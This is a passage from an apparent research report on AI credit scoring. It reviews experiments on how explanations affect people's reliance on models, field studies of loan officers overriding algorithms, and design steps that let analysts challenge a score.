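An earlier experiment helps explain why people react to some biased reasons and accept others. *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, reports an experiment in which people identified occupations from short biographies with help from an AI, whose explanations highlighted words that had influenced its suggestion. When these words were clearly connected with gender and irrelevant to the job, people overrode the AI more often, which counteracted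 some of its stereotyped suggestions. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people followed the AI more often, including when it made a stereotyped mistake.

The explanations didn't help these participants tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They reacted to how the reasons looked, and Goyal and colleagues point out that some of the participants' overrides made the outcome less fair. A credit analyst could likewise override a sound decision because one of the reasons looks improper, or accept a biased one because all of them look financial.

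The influence may also last after the advice is gone. Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin studied bids for rental housing in 2023. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations from a biased model in that study led people to make less fair decisions even when they no longer had the model's predictions or explanations.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested telling people about the bias directly. In the study, 48 people without professional experience made parole decisions unaided, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions made with the chart showed less ethnic and sex bias than unaided decisions, but the chart improved fairness only marginally compared with recommendations alone.

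Daish and colleagues balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the bias figures at random. The chart may have reminded people to think about fairness, but it didn't describe a real fault in the advice they received. The study therefore doesn't replicate the lending experiment or show that people can correct a biased model.

### Unusual applicants

An explanation of a score usually won't reveal that the applicant differs from the people in the model's training data. It shows how much each input contributed to the score, but not how many similar borrowers the model learned from. If a lender trained its model on salaried employees, the explanation for a self-employed electrician will still list her card use and payment record, just as it would for an employee.

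A strange contribution can occasionally reveal an error in the model. The three-input model described earlier gives a 0.1% probability of default to a borrower who has missed five payments and uses 90% of his credit limit, but has worked for the same employer for 40 years. Relative to the average applicant, his missed payments add 3.8 to his log-odds of default and his card use adds 1.0, but his time in the job subtracts 8.6. An analyst who sees these figures should suspect that the formula doesn't work for someone who has been in a job that long.

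But seeing a model's workings can also distract people from its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that had either two inputs or eight, and only some of them could see how the model calculated its prediction. The test included some very large errors. For an apartment with an actual price of $649,000, the two-input model predicted $1.19 million, 83% too high.

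People who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers attributed this to information overload, saying the extra figures took up attention people needed to notice that something was wrong. The experiment used simple models and apartment prices, so it shows that transparency can have this effect but not how often it would in lending.

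Belton and colleagues suggest that overload may also have affected the result for the false data in their experiment. The feature list had one row and the data list had six, so the false entry was easier to find in the feature list. Overload can't explain their result for the refusal based on one item, because the lists were the same lengths as before and people did better with the longer one. A short explanation makes it easier to check the items it lists, but harder to think of what else the model should have considered.

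An analyst needs information about the training data to judge whether an applicant is unusual. For the man with 40 years in his job, the analyst would need to know how many past borrowers had stayed in a job that long, and how many of those had also missed several payments. If only three had done both, the analyst would know to rely less on the 0.1% estimate, even though three borrowers are too few to produce a better one.

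### The wrong cut-off

Most explanations of a score also don't reveal when someone has applied the wrong policy. The electrician's 24% fails the 20% cut-off for an unsecured loan, but would pass the 33% cut-off if she pledged her van. The contributions to her score are the same in both cases, so an analyst couldn't tell from them that someone had recorded her secured loan as unsecured.

A counterfactual is different because its calculation includes the cut-off. If it shows the electrician how to reach 20%, an analyst who knows that her loan is secured can see that the target is wrong. The error would be easier to spot if the screen showed the loan type and the cut-off beside the score. None of the experiments described here tested whether people notice this kind of error.

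### Facts the model never had

The electrician's two-year maintenance contract is missing from her explanation because the application form had no field for it. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the model calculates her score from her record alone, and the software calculates the explanation from the model, her record and perhaps the records of other applicants. Another applicant with the same record but no contract would get the same score and explanation.

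This applies to Shapley values, rules and counterfactuals. Similar past cases are a partial exception, because a note about a contract in another electrician's file might prompt the analyst to ask whether this applicant has one. The note can't show whether she does.

Suppose 100 applicants have records like hers and 24 of them default. Twenty of the 100 have a maintenance contract, and only two of those default, compared with 22 of the other 80. The model is perfectly calibrated for the 100 as a group, but an applicant with a contract has a 10% risk, well below the cut-off.

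Bayes' rule shows how much difference a missing fact makes. With *D* for default and *R* for repayment,

$$\frac{P(D\mid x,w)}{P(R\mid x,w)}=\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(R\mid x)}\times\frac{P(w\mid D,x)}{P(w\mid R,x)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of default according to the score, which for the electrician are 24 to 76, or 0.32. Among borrowers with the same record, the second fraction divides how common the fact is in defaulters by how common it is in repayers. Two of the 24 defaulters have contracts, or 8%, compared with 18 of the 76 repayers, or 24%. The ratio is 0.35, which lowers the odds to 0.11 and the probability of default to 10%.

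Her odds of default need to fall only to 0.25 to reach the 20% cut-off, so a fact about 1.3 times as common among repayers as among defaulters would be enough. The warehouse worker starts at 55%, so he would need a fact about five times as common among repayers. Missing information can therefore change the decision most easily near the cut-off, and an analyst needs much stronger evidence to approve someone far above it.

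The comparison has to be between people with the same record, to avoid the double counting described earlier. If the model uses the electrician's bank balance, and contractors with steady work tend to have higher balances, her score already includes some of the benefit of the contract. An analyst rarely has figures like the 8% and 24% above and has to make a judgement. The lender could improve on that judgement by recording whether similar borrowers repaid.

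To find what the model lacks, the analyst has to start from the applicant's circumstances and compare them with a full list of the model's inputs, including those that had no effect on this score. The list should also show how the lender defines each input and when it collected the data. A short list of the main reasons isn't enough. In the FCA experiment, the lender had the £280,000 income on file, but the feature list left it out because the algorithm hadn't used it.

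The dates of the inputs matter because a fact can be missing even when the model has an input for it. A credit report from last month won't include a loan the applicant took out yesterday, and an income figure from a tax return may describe a business that has since changed. The analyst can look for such changes in recent bank statements, invoices and contracts, and ask the applicant what has happened since.

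The missing fact may also be bad news. If the electrician's largest customer has just gone bankrupt, her payment record may stay perfect for several months. Her score and its explanation won't change during that time, and the analyst will probably learn about the bankruptcy only by asking who her customers are.

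## What happens when loan officers can overrule the model?

A loan officer can call the electrician and ask who her customers are, which participants in the laboratory experiments couldn't do. Studies of working lenders are therefore better evidence on whether a person can correct a model. The main weakness of these studies is that lenders rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

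### Explanations for working evaluators

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators judged each application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers tested all four combinations of limited or rich information about the applicant and a visible or hidden rationale for the recommendation.

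The final decisions, both approvals and refusals, were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's summary of his own research, showing the rationale reduced the benefit of working together when evaluators had limited information and increased it when they had rich information. The reduced benefit resembles the findings from laboratory studies, where people had little besides the explanation to test the advice against.

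The researchers trace much of the benefit to what they call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators disagreed more often when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case. For example, the software might list a shopkeeper's high sales as a reason to approve her and her high card receipts as a reason to refuse her, even though the receipts record most of the same sales. An evaluator who sees both reasons can tell that something is odd without knowing which one is wrong.

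Such clues matter because the value of overrides depends on which cases people choose. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, an evaluator who overrides 10 at random will on average correct one mistake and introduce nine.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they approached decisions differently, but these disagreements didn't improve the outcome, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. In the ASU News interview, Lu says that showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they overrode the algorithm, but made them better at choosing when to do it. Evaluators who saw the rationale made fewer wrong refusals without making significantly more wrong approvals.

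A second field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, also varied the information and explanations that evaluators received. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) found that evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. Evaluators connected newly noticed features of an application with others they had overlooked, which sometimes let them correct the machine. Lu and Zhang also report smaller gender gaps and more accurate predictions. The gain in accuracy matters because a lender can lower its default rate just by refusing more people.

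These are the most encouraging results for explanations in lending. However, neither abstract gives the number of evaluators or the size of the improvement, so it is unclear whether the gains would cover the evaluators' wages. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than a replication by a separate team. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators also committed to a decision before seeing the algorithm's, whereas a credit analyst usually sees the score first.

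Lu's research summary lists two more field experiments in microlending, both still under review. In one, prompts to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances improved accuracy. In the other, the lender presented the evaluators as the main authority and the algorithm as their assistant. The evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible for the result, but the summary reports only that their decisions did not get worse.

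### A slider for credit lines

Another way to measure the value of human judgement is to make overriding easier for only some lenders. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did this with trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts late payment and uses the prediction to give each customer a score and a recommended credit line.

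The researchers randomly chose half of 428 suppliers to receive a slider for setting credit lines. It started at the recommended credit line, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect the supplier's expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw the recommendation without a slider but could still depart from it, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. After the slider was introduced, the gap between actual and recommended credit lines grew 18% more among suppliers who had it than among those who didn't.

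Costello and colleagues measured the slider's effect on lending by comparing the changes in the two groups. For example, if late payments fell from 20% to 17% among suppliers with the slider and from 20% to 19% among the rest, they would attribute two percentage points of the drop to the slider, because the other point would probably have happened without it.

Customers' later payments and credit scores improved more when suppliers had the slider. These suppliers didn't expand their total lending, so the improvement came from moving credit between customers. Their increases were much larger on average than their cuts, which suggests that discretion was particularly useful for finding customers the model had underrated.

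The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque private firms, those with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For public companies and for private firms on social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Human judgement therefore did not help with every small private firm, because the platform could get information about many of them from other sources.

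When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the group with the slider did worse on credit risk but had a larger increase in future sales orders. Costello and colleagues think these suppliers may have accepted more risk to win business. If so, an override that looks like a mistake when judged by late payments can still serve a purpose the model doesn't account for.

The experiment was short, and trade credit differs from a bank loan because the supplier also profits from selling the goods. One of the two outcomes, the customer's later credit score, comes from the platform's own model. An improvement in this outcome partly shows that suppliers anticipated how the model would revise its score, so the payment records are stronger evidence. Costello discloses that she sits on the platform's advisory board.

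### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers alone made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and a model alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers to make the final decisions with the model's help. Regulators had capped the lender's interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge for risk, and competition was pushing it to serve a broader range of small businesses.

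The model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it would refuse. The system then assigns the file to an officer at random. The officer spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee handling the application. After the meeting, the officer decides and must record the reasons and any new information.

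Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. This is a share of approved loans, so it can't be compared with the earlier override rates, which are shares of applicants. On average, the officers offered 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, while the model had suggested 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months.

The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan. The researchers estimate that it would have earned 12,109 yuan by following the model, so the officers raised profit by about 9%. As a share of the amount borrowed, their average contribution was only 0.2%, and they made 43% of the loans less profitable. Even after the researchers capped the extreme values, the contribution ranged from a loss of 23.6% to a gain of 11.4%.

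The average depends on an estimate of what would have happened under the model's terms. In the researchers' example, the model's terms were a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that under the model's limit the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid just as reliably, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

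But the officer's terms earned 5.9% on the money lent, while the model's would have earned 7.0%. The officer's loan made more profit because it was twice as large. If the lender could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the model's terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, more than it made from the officer's loan. Across the whole sample, too, the officers' decisions may not have been better for the lender, since their limits were 27% higher than the model's but profits were only 9% higher.

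For loans the model would have refused, Chen and colleagues assume the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. They acknowledge that all these estimates contain errors, and put more weight on their findings about when officers help or do harm.

### Soft information, ties and tiredness

To find out, they compared loans with and without certain features. They had three assistants sort 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, then trained a language model to sort the rest. The table shows their results converted to yuan per 100,000 borrowed. For comparison, the officers' average contribution was 209 yuan.

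| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +370 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +220 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
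| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41% | −700 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer requested documents the model had processed | 18% | −480 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours | 26% | −230 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5% | −380 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer noted that the borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation, which was now finished. The model may well have had this second borrower's debt figures, but the officer learned why they had risen.

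A personal connection could also give an officer useful information, but any such benefit was too small to offset the harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers were more lenient with people from home. They offer a different reason for the remote areas. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they don't misrepresent applications, but probably visit those in remote areas less often. They may then be relying on a colleague's account of the borrower that is meant to sell the loan.

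The lender also put up a large screen showing each officer's progress in real time. Officers who had approved fewer loans that day than was typical for the same hours of the previous week added less value, perhaps because they were hurrying to catch up.

The researchers interpret the rows on other loans and document requests as signs of algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a model's advice even when it is better. One officer told them that more than ten years of experience gave the officers better judgement than the model. But whether a borrower has loans elsewhere is weak evidence of the officer's attitude. These borrowers' files may just be more complicated, leading officers to make more mistakes.

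The document requests are even harder to interpret. Officers who ask for bank statements that the model has already processed may be wasting time, or they may be checking for the kind of false entry this report has described. They may also ask more often when a file looks suspicious. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the features in one analysis, so it isn't good evidence against checking a model's data.

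The last two rows are the evidence on fatigue. The busiest hours were 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. The system assigns files at random, but the time of approval isn't random, and officers may leave certain files until the end of the day. The study measured the time of day and the date, so fatigue is a plausible explanation that it didn't test directly.

### When the lender changed its officers' targets

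Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans they approved mattered most. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and to the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

In the second half of the year, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas shrank and were no longer statistically significant. These changes are consistent with officers becoming more careful about whom they trusted.

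Other losses grew once officers' pay depended more on loan quality. Being behind on approvals did more damage, and so did both features that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. The busiest hours and the days around holidays made a significant difference only after the pay change. The researchers suggest that officers then relied less on the model and found decisions more tiring.

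No group of officers stayed on the old targets for comparison. At about the same time, the lender also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers. One executive had previously run both. The separation alone could have made officers less lenient, so the new targets may not account for all of the good or bad results.

Paying people when loans are repaid can also discourage them from looking at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. The explanations could show that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, and participants who knew this were more likely to override its profitable recommendations.

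### Lenders that did better with a model

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 140,000 car loan applications. Some applications went to human underwriters and the rest to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, earned 10.2% more profit each and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, for example, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

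The published version of *Rise of the Machines* shows that underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also larger at the thresholds where underwriters had more opportunity to act against the lender's interests. According to Chen and colleagues, underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to beat competing lenders.

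The algorithm therefore had two advantages: it processed complicated data better and had no sales incentive. Indarte (2021) raises both as possible mechanisms in a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*. The distinction matters because a lender might reduce the second advantage by changing how it pays loan officers, without replacing them.

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) looked more closely at how officers use data, studying more than 30,000 loans by a Chinese lender that had no scoring model at the time. Officers saw the borrower's recorded information, phoned to find out more and decided how much to lend. Every borrower paid roughly the same interest rate, and the system assigned borrowers to officers at random.

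Liu trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict repayment. He then applied it to the remaining loans, reassigning the larger amounts to the borrowers with the highest predicted chance of repaying. He estimated that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

He found 147 variables that were strongly related to the model's predictions of repayment. The officers' decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of them. Of the variation in those decisions that came from recorded data, a simple sum of the variables' effects explained almost 90%. The same kind of sum explained only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions. The officers seem to have missed many cases where the importance of one fact depends on another, such as when a debt is harmless for one type of business but dangerous for another.

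The officers also overreacted to striking bad news in the accounts, cutting these borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. Such news appeared in 28.1% of the files of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of the files of those who repaid, so it was about 1.8 times as common among defaulters. Ignoring everything else in the file, it should raise a 10% risk of default to about 16.5%, by the Bayes calculation used earlier.

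Yet Liu's officers also had information that his model lacked. For each officer, he trained a second model to predict the officer's decisions from the recorded data. If this model predicted a loan of 50,000 yuan and the officer lent 65,000, Liu attributed the extra 15,000 to soft information. These differences strongly predicted repayment, so they weren't just whims, though some of them may reflect recorded facts that the second model failed to use properly.

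Officers also sought more information when they saw striking figures. Liu argues that a sudden jump in cash flow is worth a call because it could mean either a growing business or a one-off payment. The same bad news that distorted an officer's reading of the accounts could therefore also lead the officer to useful facts.

### Replacing an officer or adding one

A model can outperform loan officers working alone even if officers can improve on its recommendations. A lender that replaces its officers with a model analyzes the recorded data better but loses the officers' soft information. Keeping officers to review the model's recommendations can provide both benefits, although they may also overrule correct recommendations.

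Suppose officers working alone earn a lender 100 per application and a model alone earns 110. Officers who follow the model except when a telephone call reveals something new might raise this to 113. Officers who also second-guess the model's assessment of the accounts might lower it to 105. The model outperforms officers working alone in both cases, so that comparison doesn't show whether the lender should keep the officers.

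The field studies give some idea of when an officer will help. Suppliers improved on the platform's model when the platform had little information about a firm. At the lender studied by Chen and colleagues, officers helped more when they recorded facts from the meeting. They did worse on borrowers with several loans, and the car-loan underwriters in the experiment by Jansen and colleagues similarly did worse on complex cases. Complexity alone is therefore a poor reason to let a person overrule a model, though it may justify looking for missing facts.

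Soft information can also lose its value when too many applicants write with a language model. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write their applications. At 15–30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers and default rates didn't change. At 60–75%, the applications became too similar to tell apart. Evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve anyone, and the loans performed worse. The paper is still under review, but its result is a reason to value a conversation or a signed contract above a well-written application.

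### Bias among evaluators

Human judgement can bring in prejudice along with soft information. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied evaluators on a microlending platform. An earlier version, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), explains that applicants don't visit a branch, so evaluators judge them from submitted information, including demographic details.

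The evaluators favoured women partly out of preference, treating them better than men who were equally likely to repay. The rest of the favouritism came from beliefs about how reliably each sex repays, and this part faded as evaluators saw how repeat applicants had repaid earlier loans.

In simulations, removing either kind of bias raised the platform's profit, because the platform approved more men who would repay. It also narrowed the gap between men's and women's approval rates, both overall and among applicants who would repay. Machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' decisions inherited the bias, but usually to a smaller degree. Training them on data without the human bias made them fairer still, especially for new applicants.

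Hu and colleagues suggest using human judgement, with its bias reduced, for new applicants and models for repeat applicants. This division depends on conditions at one platform, and evaluators elsewhere may favour men. Mistaken beliefs can persist on other platforms too, because an evaluator who underrates men will approve fewer of them and so see fewer of the repayments that would prove the belief wrong.

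### Outcomes that the lender never sees

The same gap in the evidence makes all overrides hard to judge. The lender gets a repayment record when an officer approves someone the model would refuse, but not when the officer refuses someone the model would approve.

Suppose an officer refuses 100 applicants who passed the cut-off, and 25 of them would have defaulted. If the lender gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default, lending to all of them would have lost 2,500. The officer saved the lender that amount, even though 75 of the applicants would have repaid. If only 15 would have defaulted, lending would have earned 2,500, so the refusals cost the lender money. The lender's records look the same in both cases because they don't show which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

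This also affects how officers behave. An officer whose bonus depends on default rates is penalized for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals. The Chinese lender's new targets partly offset this by rewarding the number of approvals, but an officer can meet such a target without approving the right applicants.

The gap is smaller in the slider experiment because suppliers mostly raised or lowered credit lines. The platform also collects payment records from many suppliers, so its data may still cover a customer after one supplier cuts that customer's credit. However, the size of a credit line can affect whether a customer pays on time, and nobody can observe the same customer under both limits.

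Liu avoids the problem by moving money only between borrowers who had already received loans. He has to estimate how they would have repaid larger loans, but not what would have happened to refused applicants. His 38% therefore doesn't measure whether the officers refused the right people.

Random assignment made the two groups of applicants in the car-loan experiment alike, but the borrowers could still differ because the underwriters and the algorithm each chose whom to approve. The group with the higher profit per loan can therefore make less in total. If an algorithm approves 50 of 100 applicants and earns 110 on each loan, it makes 5,500, while underwriters who approve 60 and earn 100 on each make 6,000. A lender would need the approval rates as well as the 10.2% difference in profit per loan to work out its total gain. Some loans were also still running when the study ended, so Jansen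 and colleagues had to predict later defaults from records going back to 1997.

Chen and colleagues have no data on refused applicants, because privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping them. They argue that this doesn't matter for their comparison. The lender told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves, so both would have refused almost everyone missing from the data. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on the lender's word and doesn't show whether the officers and the model were both wrong to refuse some of them.

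The data offer an unusual view of the model's refusals because officers approved about 11,000 applicants whom it would have turned away. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, so the model would have refused many people who eventually paid. The loans it would have refused earned less than those that both the officer and the model approved. Because officers chose which applicants to approve, the data can't show how the model's other refusals would have turned out. They also can't show how borrowers would have fared with a gentler lender, since this one collects debts aggressively, contacting relatives and going to court if necessary.

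Wang and colleagues measured correct refusals as well as correct approvals, which requires repayment records for people the evaluators refused. These records exist if the lender makes the loans anyway, or if the evaluators judge old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows. The abstract doesn't specify the method, which matters because evaluators may be less careful when their decisions don't affect who gets a loan. Hu and colleagues rely on simulation instead, so their estimate of the profit lost by refusing men depends on their model of how evaluators decide and borrowers repay.

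A lender that assigns applications to officers at random can check whether some refusals were right by comparing strict and lenient officers. Suppose one officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants and has 6 defaults, while another approves 70 and has 10. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one approved, the extra 10 borrowers account for 4 of the defaults. At the gains and losses used above, lending to those 10 loses 1,000 overall, so the strict officer was right to refuse them as a group. The calculation fails if the officers disagree about whom to approve as well as how many, and it needs far more than 100 applicants per officer.

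A more direct test is to approve a small random sample of the people officers would refuse. If their true default rate is 24%, each loan loses 20 on average, so 500 loans would cost the lender about 10,000. A sample of that size would measure the default rate to within about four percentage points. But about 120 of the 500 borrowers would default, and some of them would be left with debts and damaged credit records that they would have avoided if they had been refused.

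## What does an analyst need to challenge a score?

An analyst who learns by phone about the electrician's maintenance contract has good reason to question her score. To change the decision, the analyst also needs a standard to judge the score against, the authority to act, and enough time and motivation to look for problems.

### Explanation and justification

*A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, distinguishes explanations from justifications. An explanation helps someone understand why the system gave a result. A justification is meant to convince someone that the result is a good one, which takes a standard from outside the system and evidence that the decision meets it. Henin and Le Métayer built a prototype based on this distinction and applied it to a credit decision system.

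The warehouse worker was refused because two missed payments, high card use and a short time in his job raised his score. This explanation is true even though the missed payments weren't his. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to defend at least three claims: that it loses money on average when the risk is above 20%, that borrowers with scores near 55% default about that often, and that the record belongs to him. The analyst can ask for evidence of each, and a payment record would disprove the last one.

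Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people can't contest a decision if they know how the system works but not the rationale for the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for contestability than being able to inspect the algorithm.

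Their argument needs adjusting for credit, because a lender can't show that refusing one person was correct. It can justify only its estimate for people with similar records and its policy for acting on that estimate. The analyst still needs the explanation, because a sound defence of the 20% cut-off wouldn't reveal that the model had used someone else's missed payments.

A justification is most useful when the system worked as designed. In an article on challenging algorithmic decisions, the University of Melbourne asks on what grounds anyone can contest a result if the algorithm followed its programmed process. An analyst with only an explanation has little basis for a challenge, but one who knows the purpose of the process can argue that the process doesn't achieve it. Asking whether a rule serves its purpose might also have helped the participants in the FCA experiment who saw the exact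 rule but missed its bad logic, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Systems built to be contested

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable system as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. Drawing on research published between 2016 and 2021, it identifies five features of such systems: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six practices for developers, such as debating the choices in a model before launch and checking its quality afterwards. The paper presents this synthesis of other people's proposals as a starting point for testing.

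Interactive control matters most to an analyst. It includes correcting or overriding a decision and, where that isn't possible, adding information about the applicant's circumstances. For example, a lender could give the analyst a field for the electrician's contract. Until the lender had enough past cases to include contracts in the model, the field wouldn't affect the electrician's score, and a person would have to weigh the contract.

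Alfrink and colleagues also describe training the system further on people's corrections. A model could learn about contracts this way, but it could also learn the analysts' prejudices, as happened with the microloan evaluators who favoured women.

One safeguard is a second automated system that checks the first one's decisions and refers any disagreement to a person. Two models that use the same credit bureau report will make the same mistake about the warehouse worker, so the second model would need a different source, such as his bank transactions.

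The framework also draws on Sarra (2020), who argues that a human in the loop isn't enough unless that person and the person affected can exchange arguments about the case. Similarly, an analyst who reports a fault in a lender's model hasn't contested the score if nobody has to reply.

### A challenge, step by step

Suppose the electrician's 24% score comes from the false card utilisation described earlier, which the model calculated without her true credit limit. To correct this, the analyst first needs the bureau's report, the application form and recent statements, shown beside the values the model received. Without them, the analyst can compare the score only with the data that produced it, as in most of the laboratory experiments.

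The analyst then makes a first decision without seeing the score and writes it down with the main reason. If the lender skips this step, nobody can tell later whether the analyst agreed with the model or just followed it. The decision can't be completely independent, because the lender sends analysts only files that score between 15% and 30%. A lender that doesn't have time to do this for every file could still learn something by requiring it for a random tenth.

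The analyst then needs to state the ground for the challenge in a form someone else can check, such as "The bureau reports no limit, but the March statement shows a limit of 10,000." A remark such as "the score seems too high" can't be checked. The ground also determines the next step. The analyst can correct false data, but has to weigh a missing fact such as the contract, and should refer a suspected fault in the model to the validator.

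The analyst enters the true limit and recalculates the score, which falls to 14%, so the electrician passes. If the software doesn't let analysts recalculate, they have to guess how much a correction would change the score. The contributions in an explanation are a poor guide to that, as the warehouse worker's case showed.

Analysts should recalculate the score even when a correction hurts the applicant. If they fix only the errors that overstate risk, some approved borrowers will be riskier than their scores suggest. The lender will then see more defaults than it expected, even though every correction was accurate.

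If the new score still fails, or the challenge is based on a missing fact, someone must have the authority to override the score. A lender might let an analyst approve small loans with scores up to 30% and send larger loans to a manager. Without this authority, an analyst with a well-founded challenge can only suggest a different decision. But people who have the authority may not use it well. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research showing that people can become complacent and rely too much on an algorithm even when the final decision is formally theirs.

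A second reviewer can catch the first analyst's mistakes, such as leniency towards a borrower from the same province. The second reviewer should see the records and the stated ground, and reach a conclusion before learning what the first analyst decided. Second reviews should include some files where the analyst agreed with the model. If the lender reviews only overrides, analysts will soon notice that they can avoid questions by agreeing.

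The lender then needs to record the original and corrected scores, both reviewers' decisions, the reason for the challenge and the evidence for it. Otherwise it can't compare the analysts' reasons with what happened to the loans.

Finally, analysts need a way to report repeated faults to the people who can change the model. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year and one file in 50 lacks a credit limit, which makes 200 faulty files. If analysts see a fifth of all files and notice half of the errors in them, they correct 20 and leave 180. Not all of those errors would change a decision, but applicants whom the system refuses automatically have no analyst to catch the mistake. Changing how the model handles missing limits would fix all 200. A named person has to receive the reports and answer them, because an analyst who never hears back will probably stop sending them.

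### Making people check

Even when a lender provides all these steps, analysts may accept the score without much thought. Researchers have tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice.

In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose changes that would cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a lender might get the least improvement from the analysts who most need it.

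A newer version of the idea is to show only part of an explanation, so that the reader has to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues report in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) that partial explanations reduced overreliance. For a credit analyst, it would matter a great deal which part was left out. Hiding the model's conclusion might make the analyst think, but hiding the 90% card utilisation would remove the clue the analyst most needs.

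Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should give people the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending an answer. For the electrician, the screen might list her punctual payments on one side and her card use on the other. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested one such design in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). With it, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with recommendations, but they also rejected slightly more good advice.

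This approach has a particular drawback in lending. A model's main advantage is that it combines many facts into one estimate, and the Chinese loan officers in Liu's study were poor at combining facts. An analyst who sees only the two lists has to combine them without the model's help. The lists also come from the model's own data, so neither would include the maintenance contract.

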